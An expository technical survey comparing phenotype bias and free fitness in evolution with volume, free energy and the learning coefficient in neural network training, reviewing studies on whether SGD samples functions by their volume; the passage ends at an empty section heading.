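Most current language models are *transformers*, which process text as a sequence of *tokens* (words or parts of words) and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different positions. Transformers contain components from both sides of the table above, so results from simpler networks may not apply to them.

Teney and colleagues gave untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model, one random token each. Each copy then generated 100 more tokens, always choosing the most likely next one. The sequences were relatively simple on average. Replacing GPT-2's usual units with ReLUs made them simpler, while tanh or sine units made them more complex. The test covers only one output sequence per network, so it doesn't measure the simplicity of the network's whole function.

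In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) fed thousands of random sequences to an untrained network and recorded which token it predicted next. For a GPT-2 design with 1.2 billion weights and sequences of 1,024 tokens, one token accounted for 10.2% of predictions, compared with about 0.002% if predictions were spread evenly across tokens. A different set of random weights favoured a different token. Both networks were closer to a constant function than chance would allow, though neither was close to constant. Li and colleagues call the effect robust across designs, but it was more than 30 times weaker in a small network based on LLaMA-2, a later model, than in a GPT-2 design of the same size. In the LLaMA-2 network, the most common token accounted for at most 0.09% of predictions.

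In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) proved a result for transformers that resembles the one for wide ReLU networks. A function's *sensitivity* at an input is the number of single-bit flips of that input that change the function's answer. If a random transformer of fixed size is wide enough for its number of layers and its output must clear a fixed margin, then with probability 1 it has sensitivity zero at many inputs once the inputs are long enough. A function chosen uniformly at random from all possible ones would have only about one such input on average.

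Any function without such inputs therefore has zero volume once inputs are long enough. Parity and "report the first bit" are examples, because flipping the first bit always changes the answer. Yet Kövér and colleagues found that transformers reliably learn to report the first bit at moderate lengths. The theorem doesn't specify the length at which it starts to matter, so it is weak evidence about any particular model. Their experiments are more informative, because they measured random transformers directly. The sensitivities clustered near zero more strongly than the theorem requires, with all four ways of drawing the initial weights.

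### Whether designers put the bias there

Teney and colleagues conclude in *Neural Redshift* that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias. They attribute the bias to components such as ReLUs, residual connections and layer normalisation, which they think became popular because researchers kept whatever worked on real data, and real data mostly have simple patterns. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) also attributes the bias to design choices, especially the choice of activation function.

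Transformers can be redesigned for particular tasks in the same way. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the fixed curves with adjustable ones, tuned them to a task, then froze them and trained new networks from scratch. The new networks learned addition and nested arithmetic two to three times as fast. But most of these gains disappeared on other tasks, where many of the tuned designs did worse than a standard transformer. The gains on ordinary text were small, although they carried over better between datasets. The standard design therefore seems to suit language better than arithmetic.

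The objection is correct about the typical random function, whose complexity depends on the units, the depth and the size of the weights. A designer can set that complexity high or low. The objection is less convincing about individual functions. With $\sigma_w=8$, the simplest functions were still far more likely than the average function, even though the typical function was complex. The general bound on frequency also limits what a designer can do. A short description is enough to specify an architecture with a weak bias, but an architecture can strongly favour one particular complex function only if its description effectively contains that function.

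A bias that comes entirely from designers' choices can still affect which functions training finds, just as a developmental bias produced by selection still affects which mutants appear. But such a bias can vary with those choices, so measurements on small ReLU networks don't establish how strong the bias is in a large transformer with different units and initial weights.

The architecture may also matter more than the particular initial weights. When Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased toward simple ones, training didn't produce complex solutions. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) treats as an open question whether any bias from the initial weights remains visible after training.

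## Free fitness in evolution and free energy in learning

When the best output is rare, its performance makes it more likely to occur, but its rarity makes it less likely. Two idealised theories specify exactly how much better an output must perform to offset a given rarity. *Free fitness* applies to populations that have evolved for a very long time, and *free energy* to a learner that follows the rules of probability perfectly. The formulas are nearly identical, but the processes they describe differ in several ways.

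### Where populations spend their time

The odds formula for rare mutations predicts which of two improvements takes over first. Given enough time, a population can also lose an improvement and find it again. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, showed that for some standard models of evolution, the share of time a population spends with each phenotype has the same mathematical form as the share of time a physical system at a fixed temperature spends in each state. Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, extended the result to a wider class of models.

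The derivation assumes that mutations are so rare that the whole population has the same genotype nearly all the time. Occasionally a mutant genotype spreads and replaces the old one.

1. The rate of switching from one genotype to a neighbouring one is the number of such mutants per generation times the chance $u(r)$ that a single mutant takes over. Here $r$ is the mutant's fitness divided by everyone else's.
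2. In the long run, switches between two genotypes happen equally often in both directions. If mutations in the two directions are also equally likely, the time spent with the second genotype, relative to the first, is $u(r)/u(1/r)$.
3. In the Moran model, where one individual at a time reproduces and another dies, $u(r)=(1-r^{-1})/(1-r^{-N})$. The ratio then simplifies to exactly $r^{N-1}$.
4. In the Wright–Fisher model, which replaces the whole population every generation, the ratio is approximately $r^{2(N-1)}$. Manhart and colleagues calculate that the exponent is accurate to within 5% even when one genotype is ten times as fit as the other.

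The time spent with a genotype of fitness $W$ is therefore proportional to $W^{\nu}$, where $\nu$ is $N-1$ or $2(N-1)$. All the genotypes in a neutral set have the same fitness, so adding them up gives

$$\text{share of time}\propto\text{frequency}\times W^{\nu}.$$

In a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, $\nu$ is 1,998. A phenotype whose frequency is 10,000 times lower than another's is equally common in the long run if it is fitter by a factor of $10{,}000^{1/1998}\approx1.0046$, an advantage of about 0.46%. The required advantage is about 4.8% with 100 individuals and about 0.0046% with 100,000. If the two phenotypes are equally fit, their long-run shares are in the same ratio as their frequencies, whatever the population size.

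Because the exponent is so large, a small change in fitness can reverse the outcome. If each leading 1 in the ten-bit map raises fitness by 0.01%, a population of 1,000 spends about 39% of its time with no leading 1s and 0.6% with ten. If each leading 1 raises fitness by 0.1%, the population spends about 84% of its time with ten. The outcome reverses near 0.035%, where the fitness gain from another leading 1 exactly offsets the halving of the neutral set.

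### Free fitness

Taking the logarithm of the formula gives each phenotype a score,

$$\Phi=\nu\ln W+\ln(\text{frequency}).$$

This is the phenotype's free fitness, and a population spends the most time with the phenotype that has the highest score.

Yoh Iwasa introduced the term in *Free fitness that always increases in evolution* (1988) for a more general quantity. Imagine many populations evolving independently, and let $\pi_g$ be the share of them that currently has genotype $g$. With symmetric mutation, their free fitness is

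$$\sum_g \pi_g\,\nu\ln W_g-\sum_g\pi_g\ln\pi_g.$$

The first term is the average logarithm of fitness, multiplied by $\nu$. The second term is the *entropy*, which is larger when the populations are spread more evenly over the genotypes. Iwasa showed that the total always rises until it reaches its maximum at the long-run distribution. A single population can still become less fit. Drift scatters populations across genotypes, most of which belong to frequent phenotypes, and this can raise the entropy by more than it lowers the fitness term.

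Real mutation isn't symmetric. When it favours some letters over others, the formula can still work if frequency is measured as the share of time a population would spend with the phenotype under mutation and drift alone. *Mutation Bias Favors Protein Folding Stability in the Evolution of Small Populations* calls this share's contribution "mutational entropy". But the derivation fails if mutation alone would carry populations around a cycle of genotypes more often in one direction than the other.

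The analogy with physics also treats $1/\nu$ as a temperature, since chance matters more in a small population. *Thermodynamics of evolution and the origin of life* argues that this treatment is justified only while the environment stays the same, and it keeps population size separate from "evolutionary temperature".

A more serious limitation is how long a population takes to reach the long-run distribution. At length 126, the average possible RNA shape has a neutral set about $10^{13}$ times smaller than that of a typical natural shape. By the formula, a population of 1,000 would have each shape equally often if the rarer one were just 1.5% fitter. But the rarer shape would take so long to appear that no real population would get near this balance, so free fitness can't explain why such shapes are missing from nature.

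### Higher mutation rates

The assumption of rare mutation is also demanding. Manhart and colleagues cite the condition that the mutation rate per site should be at most $1/(LN\ln N)$, which is about one in 83,000 for 1,000 strands of 12-letter RNA. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* notes that when each generation has many new mutants, selection for mutational robustness becomes more important than drift, as in survival of the flattest.

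Khatri, in *Survival of the frequent at finite population size and mutation rate* (2018), analysed the range in between, where $N\mu$ is near 1 and several genotypes coexist. He converted Sewall Wright's formula for the long-run mix of genotypes in a finite population into one for phenotypes. The number of genotypes for a phenotype multiplies the mutation term in this formula, so mutation pushes the population toward phenotypes with large neutral sets. Smaller populations also favour these phenotypes, because drift is stronger in them. Frequency therefore matters at every mutation rate, but the product of frequency and $W^\nu$ applies only when mutations are rare.

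### Prior odds between functions

A *Bayesian* learner starts with a prior probability for every function and multiplies it by the probability that the function gives to the observed data $D$:

$$P(f\mid D)\propto P(f)\,P(D\mid f).$$

Scaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1 gives the *posterior*. For a neural network, the natural choice of prior $P(f)$ is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function $f$.

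Suppose one function has 10,000 times the prior probability of another, but the rarer one gives each correct answer a probability about 10.5% higher. This is an advantage of 0.1 *nats* per example, because $\ln1.105\approx0.1$. Such advantages add up over independent examples, so the two functions are equally probable after

$$\frac{\ln 10{,}000}{0.1}\approx92$$

examples. The arithmetic is the same as for the 0.46% fitness advantage.

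If both functions fit all the data perfectly, however, the ratio of their posterior probabilities never changes. For example, before training, the single unit with two weights has probability 1/4 of computing the function that outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, and probability 1/8 of computing the function that copies $x_1$. Suppose the correct output in the data is 1 for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$. Only these two functions fit, and their posterior probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. More copies of the same examples would leave the odds at 2 to 1, as would any number of examples with the input $(0,0)$, where both functions output 0. The functions differ only on the input $(0,1)$, so a single noise-free example of it would rule one of them out.

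Therefore, no amount of data can overcome a bias unless it includes cases where the functions give different answers.

### Free energy and the learning coefficient

The free energy of a data set is minus the logarithm of its probability, averaged over the prior. For a network with weights $w$ it is

$$F_n=-\ln\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw,$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior density of the weights and $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples (minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer). If we include only the weights that compute a single function $f$, the integral simplifies and the free energy is

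$$nL_n(f)-\ln P(f).$$

A function can have low free energy because it fits the data well or because it has a large volume. In the example with two weights, functions with a combined volume of 3/8 fit the data perfectly, so the free energy of the data is $-\ln(3/8)\approx0.98$.

Networks with continuous outputs seldom fit data exactly, and the weights that reach the lowest possible loss may have zero volume. We therefore use $V(\varepsilon)$, the volume of weights whose expected loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. When $\varepsilon$ is small, this volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the *learning coefficient*. The table gives three examples with two weights and a uniform prior over a bounded range.

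| Extra loss near the best weights | Region within $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda$ | Shrinkage when $\varepsilon$ falls 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | Disc of radius $\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1 | 10,000-fold |
| $w_1^2$ | Strip of width $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 1/2 | 100-fold |
| $w_1^4$ | Strip of width $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ | 1/4 | 10-fold |

In the last two rows, $w_2$ has no effect on the loss, much like an unconstrained site in a genome, so it adds volume without adding to $\lambda$. If the data determine all $d$ weights of a model, and the loss rises quadratically in every direction from its minimum, $\lambda=d/2$. Neural networks have many weights that don't affect the loss or that can compensate for each other, so their $\lambda$ is usually smaller.

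The statistician Sumio Watanabe used $\lambda$ to approximate the free energy for large $n$. An informal version of the argument has three steps:

1. A weight setting whose average loss is $\varepsilon$ above the best has its contribution reduced by a factor of $e^{-n\varepsilon}$. With $n$ examples, most of the contribution comes from weights within about $1/n$ of the best loss.
2. The volume of those weights is roughly $(1/n)^{\lambda}$.
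3. The negative logarithm of this volume is $\lambda\ln n$. Adding the loss at the best weights $w_0$ gives

$$F_n\approx nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\ln n.$$

Watanabe (2012) explains in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that an older formula used half the number of parameters in place of $\lambda$, which is wrong for models like neural networks. The full expansion in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) also contains a smaller term in $\ln\ln n$ and terms that don't grow with $n$.

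The approximation implies that the preferred solution can change as data accumulate. Suppose a complex solution has a $\lambda$ that is 10 larger than a simpler solution's and an average loss that is 0.1 nats lower. The simpler solution has lower free energy until $0.1n=10\ln n$, at about 650 examples, and the complex one has lower free energy after that.

If two solutions have the same loss, the posterior increasingly favours the one with smaller $\lambda$ as the number of examples grows. *Patterning* (2026) uses this to predict which of several equally good algorithms a network will learn. If $\lambda$ is 1 for one solution and 2 for the other, going from 100 examples to 10,000 multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 100. The odds change because a solution here is a region of weights containing many slightly different functions, and new examples rule out more of the volume around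 the solution with the larger $\lambda$. The odds between two individual functions that agree on all the data stay fixed.

The prior over functions enters Watanabe's approximation only through $\lambda$ and the terms that don't depend on $n$. Those terms are negligible when $n is large enough, but they can be big. If one function has $10^{25}$ times the prior probability of another, its log prior probability is about 57.6 nats higher. If the other function fits better by 0.1 nats per example, it takes about 576 examples to offset that difference.

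### How far the two theories match

| | Evolution | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| How common an output is | Frequency of the phenotype | Volume of the function |
| How well it performs | Logarithm of fitness | Minus the average loss |
| What multiplies performance | $\nu$, up to about $2N$ | Number of examples, $n$ |
| Combined score | Free fitness | Minus the free energy |
| What the score predicts | Long-run share of time | Posterior probability |

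Population size and the number of examples occupy the same place in the formula but have little else in common. In a larger population, chance has less influence, so small differences in fitness have more effect, but the population hasn't been exposed to more of its environment. The number of examples also grows during learning, whereas a population can stay the same size indefinitely.

The number of generations is in some ways a better counterpart to the number of examples. *Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) builds on the fact that Bayes' rule is identical to the *replicator equation*, a basic model of selection that multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness every generation. A type's current share acts as its prior, and its fitness as the probability of that generation's data. Two types that are always equally fit keep the same ratio, just like two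 functions that fit all the data.

In their simulations, each organism was a rule for responding to cues from the environment, and its complexity was the number of adjustable parameters in the rule. Each level of complexity started with 2,000 organisms. The fittest organism in any single generation was usually one of the most complex, but it was a different one each time because the most complex organisms were fitting noise. The organisms that eventually took over tended to match the complexity of the environment. Simpler organisms did better at first because random complex rules were worse on average, and the simpler organisms stayed ahead if the environment changed often enough.

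This advantage for simplicity comes entirely from selection, because the simulations had no mutation and equal starting numbers removed any effect of frequency. So the result can't be evidence for the arrival of the frequent, even though both effects favour simple forms. Reproducing a map's phenotype bias in the replicator equation would require starting with a random sample of genotypes.

The two theories also make different assumptions about search. Free fitness describes a population only after it has had time to move repeatedly between phenotypes. A Bayesian posterior is correct after any number of examples, but only because the learner considers every function at once instead of searching for one. Bayesian inference also has no counterpart to the assumption of symmetric mutation, since the prior is given.

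Actual training does have to search, and gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random from the posterior. Adding a suitable amount of random noise to each step makes it do so approximately, but ordinary training doesn't add this noise. Whether ordinary training still finds functions in proportions similar to those in the posterior is an empirical question.

### Learning from rewards

Watanabe's expansion applies to learning from examples. In *reinforcement learning*, a system chooses actions and receives rewards, and training favours the choices that lead to more reward. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the expansion to this case by replacing the loss with *regret*, the amount by which a system's average reward falls short of the best possible. The free energy is then approximately $n$ times the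 regret plus $\lambda\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of episodes. The main theorem assumes that no episode's reward can exceed the best average reward available from its starting position. This is true, for example, if actions have no random consequences and the network can behave optimally.

They tested the theory on networks that steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The networks improved in sudden jumps between three kinds of behaviour. The table gives the average estimate of $\lambda$ for each behaviour, from 25 networks.

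| Stage | Behaviour | Estimated $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Head for the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Head for the cheese wherever it is | 329 |

As the theory predicts, regret fell and $\lambda$ rose at each jump. With some other settings, networks skipped the middle stage.

Rising complexity is fairly weak evidence for the theory, because a network that responds to the position of the cheese has to do more than one that ignores it. Stronger evidence came late in training, when the estimate of $\lambda$ gradually fell while the behaviour stayed almost the same. A posterior would change in the same way, since it gives more probability to solutions with a smaller $\lambda$ when regret is equal. But the experiment matches the theory only qualitatively, and Elliott and colleagues leave open how the posterior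 relates to what gradient descent does.

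## Whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume

A network usually has enough weights to fit its training data in a huge number of ways, each computing a different function on new inputs. The *sampling claim* is that gradient descent returns each of these functions with a probability close to its share of the fitting weights. If $S$ is the training data, the claim for every function $f$ that fits it is

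$$P_{\text{train}}(f\mid S)\approx\frac{P(f)}{P(S)},$$

where $P(f)$ is the prior probability of $f$ and $P(S)$ is the total for all the functions that fit. The right-hand side is the Bayesian posterior for data without noise.

The *volume hypothesis* is the weaker claim that most weights that fit the training data give functions that generalise well. This could be true even if gradient descent strongly preferred some of those functions to others. The sampling claim could also hold on a task where most weights that fit the data generalise badly, and trained networks would then generalise badly too.

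The single unit with two weights shows how training can depart from the posterior. When the correct output is 1 for the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the posterior gives 2/3 to "at least one input is 1" and 1/3 to "copy $x_1$". Suppose we start from random weights and move them in tiny steps, but only while the unit gets an example wrong. Each wrong example pushes up the weights of whichever inputs are 1. Over all starting points, 57% of runs end at "at least one input is 1" and 43% at "copy $x_1$", fairly close to the posterior. If we instead use *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for classification, the loss keeps falling as the unit becomes more confident. When training continues after both answers are right, $w_2$ keeps rising until it is positive, and every run eventually computes "at least one input is 1". The two procedures give different results even though the prior and the data, and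 therefore the posterior, are the same.

### Comparing trained networks with the posterior

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated both sides of the formula. SGD is *stochastic gradient descent*, the usual training method, which calculates each step from a small random batch of examples. In their main test, networks with two layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned from 10,000 images to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. The researchers identified each function by the labels it gave to 100 test images, so there were $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible functions that fit the training data.

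To estimate the left-hand side, they trained a million networks from random starting weights, stopped each one as soon as it made no errors on the training images, and counted how often each set of test labels came up. They couldn't estimate the right-hand side by drawing random weights, because almost none would fit 10,000 images. Instead they used the fact that the outputs of a very wide random network on any set of images follow a joint normal distribution (a *Gaussian process*). The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for different images are correlated. Given the training labels, a standard formula gives the distribution of the test outputs, and they drew a million samples from it.

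For the common functions, the training probability and the posterior probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten, although the average function that fits the training data has a probability of only about $10^{-30}$. The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the probability under both methods. The 913 functions that both methods found had 97.7% of the probability in training and 99.96% in the posterior. Average test error was 1.88% for the trained networks and 1.61% for the posterior.

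Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations with image networks trained on pictures of clothing, with a text network trained on film reviews and with a small set of radar signals. The correlations also held for four variants of SGD. They were weaker with cross-entropy loss, where estimating the posterior required a further approximation. More training data made the agreement closer.

The 913 functions provide fewer than 913 independent pieces of evidence. Networks misclassified some test images much more often than others, and errors on different images were nearly independent, so the probability of a function was roughly the product of separate probabilities, one for each image. Two methods that often misclassify the same few images, at similar rates, will therefore give similar probabilities to most of the common functions.

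The agreement broke down when the researchers replaced 20% of the training labels with random ones. The functions that both methods found had 99.3% of the posterior probability but only 24.3% of the probability in training, and the trained networks made more than twice as many test errors (13.4% compared with 5.8%). Mingard and colleagues explain that noisy labels make the posterior much less uneven, so differences in volume no longer outweigh the other factors that affect training.

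Training settings mattered even with clean labels. With Adam, a popular variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.1% to 2.7%, even though the posterior doesn't depend on the batch size. The researchers call such effects second-order because the probabilities of functions differ by so many orders of magnitude, but this one more than doubled the test error.

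They suggest that a function with a large volume tends to have a large *basin of attraction*, the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. They compare this to the arrival of the frequent because they stopped training as soon as the network fit the data, before it could settle into any long-run balance. This could plausibly explain a correlation when volumes differ enormously, but it doesn't make the two quantities equal.

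### Guessing weights until they fit

If the volume hypothesis is true, a network should generalise well however we find its weights, as long as the method doesn't favour weights that generalise badly. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports an early test in which the same network was trained with 11 gradient methods and two non-gradient methods. The network generalised far better than a linear model with every method.

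Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, tested training methods that don't use gradients. One of them, *guess and check*, draws all the weights at random, keeps the network if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise tries again. With small training sets, the gradient-free methods achieved test accuracy comparable to SGD. Chiang and colleagues also showed that bad solutions exist, by adding a penalty that forced SGD to fit 11 training examples while failing on five test examples. Ordinary SGD didn't find such solutions. They concluded that the shape of the loss landscape explains generalisation and that SGD's biases are secondary.

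In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced much of this similarity to the starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Weights that large make a network's outputs large, so the loss is already tiny once the network classifies all the examples correctly, and SGD almost stops. Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 networks per method and 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With standard starting weights, which are scaled to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because the scale of the weights doesn't affect these ReLU networks' classifications.

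If SGD sampled the fitting weights in proportion to volume, its networks would have the same average accuracy as those found by guess and check. But typical fitting weights are much less accurate than the ones SGD finds, so the sampling claim is false for these networks. The gap is also evidence against the volume hypothesis. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks found by guess and check, it improved nearly all of them.

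They then varied the size of the networks to separate the architecture's bias from the optimiser's. Making networks wider improved SGD but had almost no effect on guess and check, so they attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers made guess and check worse and either harmed SGD or left it unchanged, which they attribute to the architecture. Chiang and colleagues had reported that width also helps guess and check, but they compared networks at equal loss after dividing the outputs by a measure of weight size. Peleg and Hein found the opposite trend with a different measure. Comparing plain test accuracy avoids this dependence on the choice of measure.

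These results apply only to tiny training sets. A random labelling fits $n$ yes-or-no examples with probability $2^{-n}$, which is one in 65,536 for 16 images and about one in four billion for 32. Peleg and Hein stopped at 32 images and do not claim that extra layers hurt when data are plentiful.

### Counting networks by accuracy

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) handled larger training sets by estimating how many networks have each level of accuracy. Its networks classified images into ten types instead of two and had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either 1 or −1.

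Their method, the Wang–Landau algorithm, takes a random walk through the possible networks. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the current estimate of the number of networks with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. The walk repeats these steps:

1. Flip a few weights at random to propose a new network, and measure its accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Move there with probability $\min\left(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\right)$, and otherwise stay put.
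3. Raise the estimate $g$ for whichever pair of accuracies the walk is now at.

The second step steers the walk away from common accuracies and toward rare ones. Once the walk visits all accuracies about equally often, the researchers make the increases in step 3 smaller and continue until the estimates settle. The largest run took 645 hours.

The table gives results for the base network. The third column shows the most common test accuracy among networks that fit all the training images. Nearly all of these networks have a test accuracy close to this value, because the number of networks falls steeply at higher and lower accuracies.

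| Images | Training examples | Random fitting networks | Gradient descent | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that volume matters more as the amount of data grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. According to Pakman and colleagues, that study used larger training sets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalised at least as well as networks trained with carefully tuned SGD.

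The gap clearly narrows between 30 and 300 examples, but the trend is less clear after that. With SGD in place of full gradient descent, the gap grew between 300 and 600 examples in three of the six combinations of network and dataset. The gap in points can also shrink simply because both methods improve. On digits, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600. On clothing, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. Larger datasets therefore give the volume hypothesis more support, but the sampling claim still fails for these networks at 600 examples.

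There is also a theoretical reason to expect random fitting weights to generalise when data are plentiful. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a ReLU network of width $W$ and depth $D$ and draw its weights uniformly from all those within a fixed range that fit $n$ examples. Suppose a smaller network, of width $w$, could also explain the data. The large network can contain the small one and leave most of its other weights nearly free, much as unconstrained sites enlarge a neutral set. They prove that the chance of an error on a new input is then, with high probability, at most about

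$$\frac{wWD}{n},$$

multiplied by factors that depend mainly on the small network's depth. With $W=1{,}000$, $D=10$ and $w=10$, the numerator is 100,000, although the large network has about 10 million weights. The bound needs far more than 100,000 examples to be useful here, so it can't explain success with small datasets. It supports the volume hypothesis for simple targets, but because it concerns random weights, it can't show that gradient descent samples them evenly.

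### The volume around one trained network

Counting every fitting network is impossible for large models, but we can estimate the volume around a single one. Starting from its weights, we move in a random direction $u$ until the network's behaviour changes by more than a chosen amount, and record the distance $r(u)$. If straight lines from the starting point reach the whole region, its volume in $d$ dimensions is

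$$V=V_d\times\text{average of }r(u)^d,$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1.

Estimating volume from a sample of directions is difficult because each direction's contribution grows as its length raised to the power of the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a direction that reaches 5% further than another counts about $10^{21}$ times as much, since $1.05^{1000}\approx1.5\times10^{21}$. A few rare directions can therefore hold nearly all the volume, and an ordinary random sample will miss them and give far too low an estimate. Adam Scherlis and Nora Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce this error by using gradient information to sample long directions more often, then correcting the average for this oversampling. They found smaller volumes around networks that had overfitted and generalised badly.

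We would expect this if the volume hypothesis were true, but it isn't enough to establish the hypothesis. Even if each bad solution took up little volume, bad solutions could together fill most of the weight space that fits the training data if there were enough of them, just as complex outputs can together outweigh simple ones because there are more of them.

### The optimiser's own preferences

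*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) surveys research on the main rival explanation, that gradient-based training itself tends to find solutions that generalise. The clearest case is a linear classifier trained on examples that a straight boundary can separate. Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on the usual loss converges to the boundary with the largest *margin*, or distance to the nearest example. Many other boundaries fit the examples equally well, but the result does not depend on their volume.

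Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. As they made networks wider, the estimated margins of the SGD solutions grew strongly, while those from guess and check grew only slightly. They also kept training their networks after the data had been fitted, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first fit. Longer training gives an optimiser's bias more time to take effect, as it does in the unit with two weights. But longer training can't explain the whole difference, because after a single pass through the data SGD was still more accurate than guess and check at the same normalised loss.

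Features that a network learns early can also block later ones. With cross-entropy, an example pushes on the weights in proportion to the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. If an early feature raises the probability of the right answer from 50% to 99%, this push falls fiftyfold, leaving little to drive the learning of a second feature that would also have worked. What the network learns then depends on which feature it picks up faster, which needn't be the one with more volume. The experiment with digits and coloured bands can't separate these explanations, because colour is probably both quicker to learn and simpler. A better test would use a rule that has a large volume but is slow to learn by gradient descent.

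### How long networks remember their starting weights

If training samples the posterior, changing the starting point should affect the result only if it also changes the prior. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* tests this by multiplying the random starting weights of image networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5. The networks contain batch normalisation, which, like layer normalisation, should remove most of the factor's effect on the functions that random weights produce. Accuracy should therefore be roughly the same for every factor if the sampling claim is correct.

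For SGD with a low learning rate, test accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 85.0% with the smallest starting weights to 58.6% with the largest, although all these networks had fitted at least 99.5% of the training data. Extending training from 300 passes through the data to 5,000 made almost no difference. With Adam and two other optimisers, accuracy varied by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

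The study explains the difference by how much random noise and other disturbances build up during training. For SGD with batch size $b$ and learning rate $\eta_k$ at step $k$, forgetting depends on

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_k \eta_k^2.$$

Taking ten times as many steps increases this sum tenfold, but raising the learning rate tenfold increases it a hundredfold. In networks trained with batches of 16, raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the spread from 22.8 points to 9.7. A standard, well-tuned training recipe, which also includes a penalty on large weights, eliminated the spread and reached 94.2% accuracy.

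These results are strong evidence against the sampling claim as a general law, but weaker evidence against it for well-tuned training. Even with well-tuned training, the outcome can not depend on the size of the starting weights and yet training may not sample functions in proportion to their volume. The optimiser could instead be strongly biased towards particular solutions wherever it starts, as it is for the unit with two weights when training continues.

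### Simplicity bias as compression

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, try to predict what a network learns without specifying how it searches. They treat training as finding the shortest description of the labels, made up of a description of the model and a record of what the model fails to predict. For a given model, the description has a fixed length, while the record grows with the number of examples. A network should therefore use a simple shortcut until it has enough examples to justify a more complex but reliable rule. The trade-off is the same as in free energy, with the length of the model's description in place of minus the logarithm of its volume.

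The theory also predicts that more data can make a network less reliable. Suppose the most accurate rule on the training data uses complicated clues about where each example came from, and those clues are useless elsewhere. In a small dataset, the clues improve too few predictions to make up for the longer description they require, so the network learns a simpler, more reliable rule. With enough data, the improvement outweighs the added length, and the network learns the less reliable rule.

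Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on images of digits with a misleading colour and a watermark from a bank of random patterns. Enlarging the bank made the watermark harder to learn. They report that the features the networks relied on changed with the amount of data in the way the theory predicts.

However, the description length in the theory depends on the learning algorithm, including any preferences built into it. A successful prediction therefore shows that networks balance simplicity against fit, but not whether the preference for simplicity comes from volume or from the optimiser.

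## How pretraining changes what fine-tuning finds

The comparisons between training and volume all started from random weights, but fine-tuning a language model starts from pretrained ones. Developers usually first *pretrain* a network to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, which gives a *base model*, and then *fine-tune* it on a smaller set of examples or with rewards. Almost no random network can write a grammatical sentence, but a pretrained one can, and it keeps that ability after most small changes to its weights. Whether fine-tuning will find a behaviour therefore depends on how common the behaviour is near the pretrained weights, and its frequency under random initialisation is a poor guide.

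Evolving populations need the same correction, and conditional complexity provides it when the starting phenotype is known. For neural networks, though, a "near" behaviour can mean one that a large share of neighbouring weights give, one that the model already shows often, or one that the weights don't have to move far to reach.

### Random changes to trained weights

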